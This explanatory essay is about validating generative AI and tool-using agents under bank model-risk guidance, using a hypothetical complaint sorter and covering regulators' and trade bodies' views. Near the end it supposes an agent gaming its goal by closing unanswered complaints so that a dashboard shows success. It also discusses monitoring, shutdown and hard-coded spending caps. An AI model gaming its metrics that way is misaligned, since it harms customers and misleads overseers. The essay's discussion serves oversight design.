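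The comparison with simulations has two limits. A bank can cut a simulation's random error to a tenth by simulating a million years instead of 10,000 before it uses the estimate, but it normally runs a language model only once on each complaint, and the customer is left with that result. More runs also bring a simulation closer to the answer that its assumptions imply, whereas a language model's most common answer can be wrong however many times the bank runs it.

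The validator therefore has to look at individual outputs as well as the average. In Informa Connect's example of a well-documented finding, a system's average score for faithfulness to its sources was 0.88 over twenty runs, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The average is above the required minimum of 0.85, but if the scores are normally distributed, about 23% of runs would fall below that minimum. This supports Informa Connect's advice to report how often results miss the threshold and how bad the worst ones are.

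The Bank Policy Institute and the Institute of International Bankers propose that banks define measures of performance and track them against the system's objectives, risk thresholds and business results. This is very close to outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring, two of the three parts of validation. The two trade bodies also list validation among the possible controls on AI agents. Their objection seems to be to the independent review of a model's inputs and workings, but without an independent reviewer, the people who chose the measures would also decide whether those measures were good enough.

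They also prefer AI tools that monitor all of an agent's activity to people who review a sample. Monitoring everything eliminates sampling error. But people still need to check some of the tools' judgements, as they do with any model grader.

### Billions of parameters

The bluntest objection comes from an unnamed head of AI at a large global bank, who told Risk.net, "You cannot validate a foundation model" (*Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, 2026). A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others build applications. The best argument for the objection is that nobody can assess the conceptual soundness of billions of parameters one by one.

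The guidance doesn't require validators to evaluate the theory behind every model it covers. According to the Federal Reserve text, doing so may be important for some models, while interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models may be more practical for others. The guidance covers neural networks that flag card fraud, which can have millions of parameters with no theory behind any of them. A large number of parameters therefore doesn't make a model impossible to validate.

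Interpretability measures estimate how much each part of the input affects the output. For the sorter, the validator can use the earlier test of rerunning a complaint with one sentence removed. If removing the sentence about a stolen pension cuts the share of "escalate" answers from 95% to 20%, the sorter is relying on the right fact. It has a serious fault if removing the customer's name has the same effect.

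These results don't generalize as well as a coefficient does. A credit score that adds 0.8 for each missed payment does so for every applicant, including those it hasn't scored yet. Deleting a sentence from a letter shows what mattered in that letter, but the model may treat an unusual letter next month quite differently. The objection is therefore partly right. Validators have weaker evidence of a language model's conceptual soundness, so the bank should give it less authority than a credit score with the same measured accuracy.

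*Generative artificial intelligence in model risk management*, in the *Journal of Risk Model Validation*, keeps the principles of the 2011 guidance and adds measures of stability, sensitivity to the prompt and agreement with human judgement. Its case study is a language model that reduces the number of alerts in sanctions screening, where a bank compares customers and payments with lists of people it must not deal with. The paper reports better precision, meaning a larger share of the remaining alerts are genuine.

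This is useful evidence that a bank can validate a narrow use under existing principles. But precision alone is a poor measure. Suppose a bank gets 1,000 alerts, of which 20 are genuine, and the model dismisses 800, including one genuine alert. Precision rises from 2% to 9.5%, even though the bank has cleared a payment to a sanctioned person.

### What vendors withhold

Banks were expected to validate the conventional models they bought, even when vendors kept details secret. The Federal Reserve text advises banks to understand a vendor model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance. A bank that customizes the model should also document, justify and evaluate its changes. The sorter's prompt and parser are customizations, so the bank can fully evaluate and document them.

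The rest is harder than it would be for a credit score. A credit score's vendor built it to predict default and can show how well it has done so on past borrowers without revealing the formula. The vendor of a general language model has no such results for complaints under this bank's policy. The bank can measure performance itself, but it still lacks the model's development data and design.

The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers argue that banks can be accountable for AI without seeing every part of it. A bank's supplier may have suppliers of its own, several steps removed, whose use of AI the bank can't realistically trace. This is a fair argument against requiring banks to trace it, but the missing information still leaves a risk. Informa Connect recommends explicitly including that risk in the bank's risk appetite, the amount of risk the bank has decided to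 accept, so that someone senior has to agree to it.

The trade bodies' most useful suggestion is that regulators should put pressure on the vendors. They want standard disclosures about training data and want US regulators to use their powers under the Bank Service Company Act, which extends supervision to companies that provide certain services to banks. Regulatory pressure would probably achieve more than each bank negotiating separately.

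A Colorado law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 partly addresses this. It applies to automated systems that materially influence consequential decisions about people. According to the trade bodies' letter, developers will have to tell the businesses that use these systems about the categories of training data, known limitations and material updates. Notice of updates would be more useful to a validator than the categories of training data.

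### A system with hundreds of uses

Most banks avoided validating Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work, by classifying it as a productivity tool instead of a model, according to *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* The unnamed head of AI thinks this was right. In October 2025, BPI similarly asked regulators to exempt productivity assistants and natural-language search, among other uses. The argument for exemption is strongest for an assistant that only writes drafts. Such an assistant has no fixed task, so there is no set of correct answers to test it against, and an employee reads each draft before anyone acts on it.

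Bank of America and Goldman Sachs nevertheless validated such assistants by default before the guidance changed. In a March 2026 paper, Krishan Kumar Sharma, who works in model risk at Citi, recommended that banks in general classify both the generative system and each application built on it as models, and validate them before deployment. Sharma bases this recommendation on tests whose results are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how well the approach worked.

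Sharma agrees that foundation models are difficult to validate in the traditional sense, so Sharma and the head of AI disagree mainly about what to test. A bank that can't validate the foundation model can still validate the complaint sorter, which has a defined task, correct answers and known consequences for each kind of error.

Testing every use equally could take a bank a prohibitive amount of staff time. PwC spent about 520 hours on each of its two tests in Singapore. At that rate, 300 uses would take 156,000 hours, or about 87 people working full time for a year. Banks can reduce this by testing uses more thoroughly when errors would have more serious consequences, as they already do for other models. If 10 uses got the full 520 hours each, 50 got 100 hours each and the other 240 got five hours each, the total would fall to 11,400 hours, or a little over six people working full time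 for a year. Some of the work, such as assessing the vendor, needs doing only once.

These savings depend on sorting the uses honestly. In an August 2026 newsletter, Sultan Meghji advises banks to write down their criteria before classifying anything. Otherwise, a manager who wants a chatbot to count as low-risk could choose criteria to get that result. Meghji would then have the bank put its high-risk systems through its existing model-risk programme, and document where the programme fits them poorly and how the bank compensates.

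Uses also change after the bank has classified them. An employee who asks an assistant to tidy up meeting notes in March might ask it to summarize a loan file in June. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the boundary of appropriate use for generative tools isn't fixed, so banks have to manage it actively. One of Sharma's answers is a library of approved and validated prompts. That should work for repeated tasks, but it would remove much of the value of an assistant that people use for unexpected questions. For such questions, the bank could control where the output goes, for example by barring unvalidated summaries from credit files.

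Sharma also calls human review the most important control on hallucination. The employee who reads each Copilot draft is therefore central to both sides' arguments and needs to be tested in the same way as the sorter's reviewers.

### Versions that change faster than reviews

According to the American Banker piece on regulatory silence, practitioners consider traditional validation before deployment "nearly impossible" for these tools, partly because vendors update their models continuously. This is true of some chat assistants, whose vendors can change the model without asking. The argument is much weaker for the sorter, because the bank chose a fixed version whose parameters stay the same.

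BPI's complaint about delays is more persuasive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted about fourteen months, so a nine-month approval would have left the bank about five months to use it. But the sorter processed 1,000 complaints in 42 minutes. If the bank keeps the labelled complaints, the scoring code and a second team ready, it can test a new version within days, plus the time to label any newer complaints it needs. Much of a nine-month delay is presumably paperwork and waiting, which a bank can reduce without giving up independent review.

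The Federal Reserve guidance makes the timing and frequency of validation depend partly on how often and how much a model changes, and it sets no fixed cycle. Informa Connect would keep the annual review but add events that trigger an earlier one, such as a near miss, a new legal obligation, or results that vary more while their average stays the same.

Waiting for validation can be dangerous. The American Banker piece gives the example of a bank that can't deploy AI to defend itself against hackers because its validation process was built for models of loan losses. For conventional models, the guidance already allows a bank with an urgent need to use a model before validation is complete, under tighter limits. A bank could apply the same rule to a security tool by letting it report suspicious activity immediately but not block customers' accounts until it has been validated.

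### Whether a piece of text is an estimate

The 2026 definition of a model covers only methods that produce "quantitative estimates", and a summary of a complaint doesn't look like one. This is probably the strongest objection based on the definition's wording. The sorter is a less clear case, because "escalate" is in effect a yes-or-no prediction, and the model computes probabilities to produce it.

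The question doesn't currently affect the scope of the US guidance, because the agencies excluded generative AI by name. If they dropped that exclusion without changing the definition, the sorter would probably be covered, but a tool that wrote summaries with the same model might not be. The UK definition avoids this problem by including qualitative outputs.

The objection is a weak reason not to test. A summary that fails to mention a stolen pension can do as much harm as a wrong label, and the bank's own policy can cover both.

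The banking industry has itself benefited from a broader reading of the model-risk guidance. The American Bankers Association told the White House that banks' use of AI was already supervised, citing the guidance as an example (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). Since April 2026 that example no longer holds for generative AI, although the fair-lending and cybersecurity requirements the association also mentioned still apply.

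### The agencies' reason for the exclusion

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gives the fullest official explanation in the speech *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026). She said that supervisors had gradually applied the old guidance beyond its original purpose, and that new technology may need a different approach. She expects other risk-management practices to support the use of generative AI in the meantime. The speech also describes a wider shift in supervision towards problems that could make a bank fail. A model that sorts complaints is very unlikely to do that, so harm to customers could easily get less attention.

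American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agrees with Bowman that the agencies were right to remove a framework that didn't fit, because applying it rigidly to language models was slowing down careful projects, but it sees danger in removing the framework without a replacement. RealClearMarkets' *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026) adds that the timing was bad, since banks were just then building AI into lending and trading. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported that by September state attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the banking agencies.

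Patrick Harker, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025, takes a position between these in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026). He argues that examiners already have tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely, even though federal guidance did not set rules. The main weakness of relying on examiners is that they can only inspect evidence that exists. If the complaints bank never saved the sorter's replies, an examiner could not check the 92% accuracy figure.

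The OCC moved closer to Harker's position in November. In its framework, it tells examiners to supplement existing model-risk practices with AI-specific questions rather than treat AI as a separate category of risk. This guidance is hard to reconcile with the idea that generative AI needs an entirely different approach.

BPI cited the UK Financial Conduct Authority's "technology-neutral, outcomes-focused" approach as an example for US regulators. But the UK's bank supervisor applies its model-risk principles without exempting generative AI, so the British example supports extending the framework at least as well as exempting generative AI from it. The supervisor hasn't settled how well the principles fit AI. At an October 2025 roundtable, the Bank of England (2025) asked firms whether their frameworks under those principles were sufficient for the risks of AI.

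### Which parts of the framework carry over

Much of the framework concerns people and decisions, and works for a language model without changes. Other parts need repeated runs and margins of error where a conventional validator might expect exact agreement. The parts that depend on knowing how the vendor built the model mostly fail unless the vendor cooperates. The table also shows what changes if the system is an agent:

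| Element | For a language model | For an agent that uses tools |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose and limits on use | Carries over unchanged | Must also list the tools and permissions |
| Independent review, with power to stop the system | Carries over unchanged | The reviewer also needs to see every action |
| Inventory of systems | Carries over, with an entry for each use | Must also show which agents pass work to one another |
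| Comparison with a simpler method | Carries over unchanged | Compare with a fixed sequence of steps |
| Replicating the developer's results | Needs a statistical form: similar rates, not identical answers | Needs simulated accounts, because a rerun can't repeat real payments |
| Outcomes analysis | Needs a statistical form, with serious errors counted separately | Must judge what happened to the accounts as well as the text |
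| Sensitivity analysis | Needs a statistical form: the share of each answer before and after a change | Must also vary the tools' responses, including error messages |
| Ongoing monitoring | Needs a statistical form | Needs limits that take effect immediately |
| Review of the training data and design | Fails without the vendor | Fails without the vendor, and the tools' suppliers may matter too |
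| Finding out about changes | Tests can detect some changes; the rest require notice from the vendor | The tools can change as well |
| Risk across several models | Fails unless vendors disclose shared base models | Worse, because one agent's error can become another's input |

The last row is based on Federal Reserve guidance that banks should assess model risk in aggregate, because models that share data, assumptions or methods can fail together. A bank that buys its AI products can do this properly only if it knows which of them share a base model.

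### Agents that act through tools

Turning a language model into an agent makes validation harder, even if the model itself stays the same. Suppose the bank lets the sorter look up a customer's account, decide whether a charge was wrong, issue a refund, write to the customer and close the complaint. If each of the five steps is right 98% of the time and mistakes are independent, the whole sequence is right only about 90% of the time. But mistakes may well not be independent, because a wrong lookup at the start can make every later step wrong. The validator therefore has to test whole sequences instead of multiplying the results for each step.

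Some of the statistical remedies also stop working. The bank can take a majority vote over the sorter's labels, but not over refunds it has already issued. It can hold a vote before each payment, but then it needs a separate control that blocks the payment until the vote is over.

The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers distinguish agents by how much freedom they have. They report that banks often rely on standard testing and outcomes analysis for an agent that follows a constrained process. For a more autonomous agent, banks also specify where it may act alone, where a person must approve and how to shut it down. This division is sensible and makes permissions part of what the validator tests. The trade bodies add that AI agents overseeing other agents have in some contexts been more accurate than people, but they give no figures, so a bank should measure this for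 itself.

Agents can also cause harm without making an obvious error. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an agent pursuing its assigned goal can take an unexpected action, that the resulting weakness may be hard to spot in real time, and that the problems can compound while the agent keeps working. For example, an agent told to reduce the number of open complaints might close any complaint whose customer hasn't replied within a day. A dashboard that tracked only the number of open complaints would show success.

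Errors are also harder to trace when several agents work together. The American Banker piece on unanswered questions contrasts the 2011 guidance, under which each model had a named owner and validator, with networks in which one agent's output is the next one's input. If a lookup agent misreads a date and a refund agent then pays the wrong customer, both teams can show that their own agent passed validation. The bank needs to validate the combined process and make one person responsible for it.

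Ordinary software can limit some of the damage. The bank could cap the agent at $200 per refund and $5,000 a day, and enforce the caps in code that the agent can't change. A validator can test that code with conventional methods, because the rule is simple and gives the same result every time. The bank can then lose at most $5,000 a day from refunds, however the language model behaves. A spending cap doesn't stop the agent from revealing a customer's address or closing a report of a stolen pension, so the bank should require a person to approve those actions.
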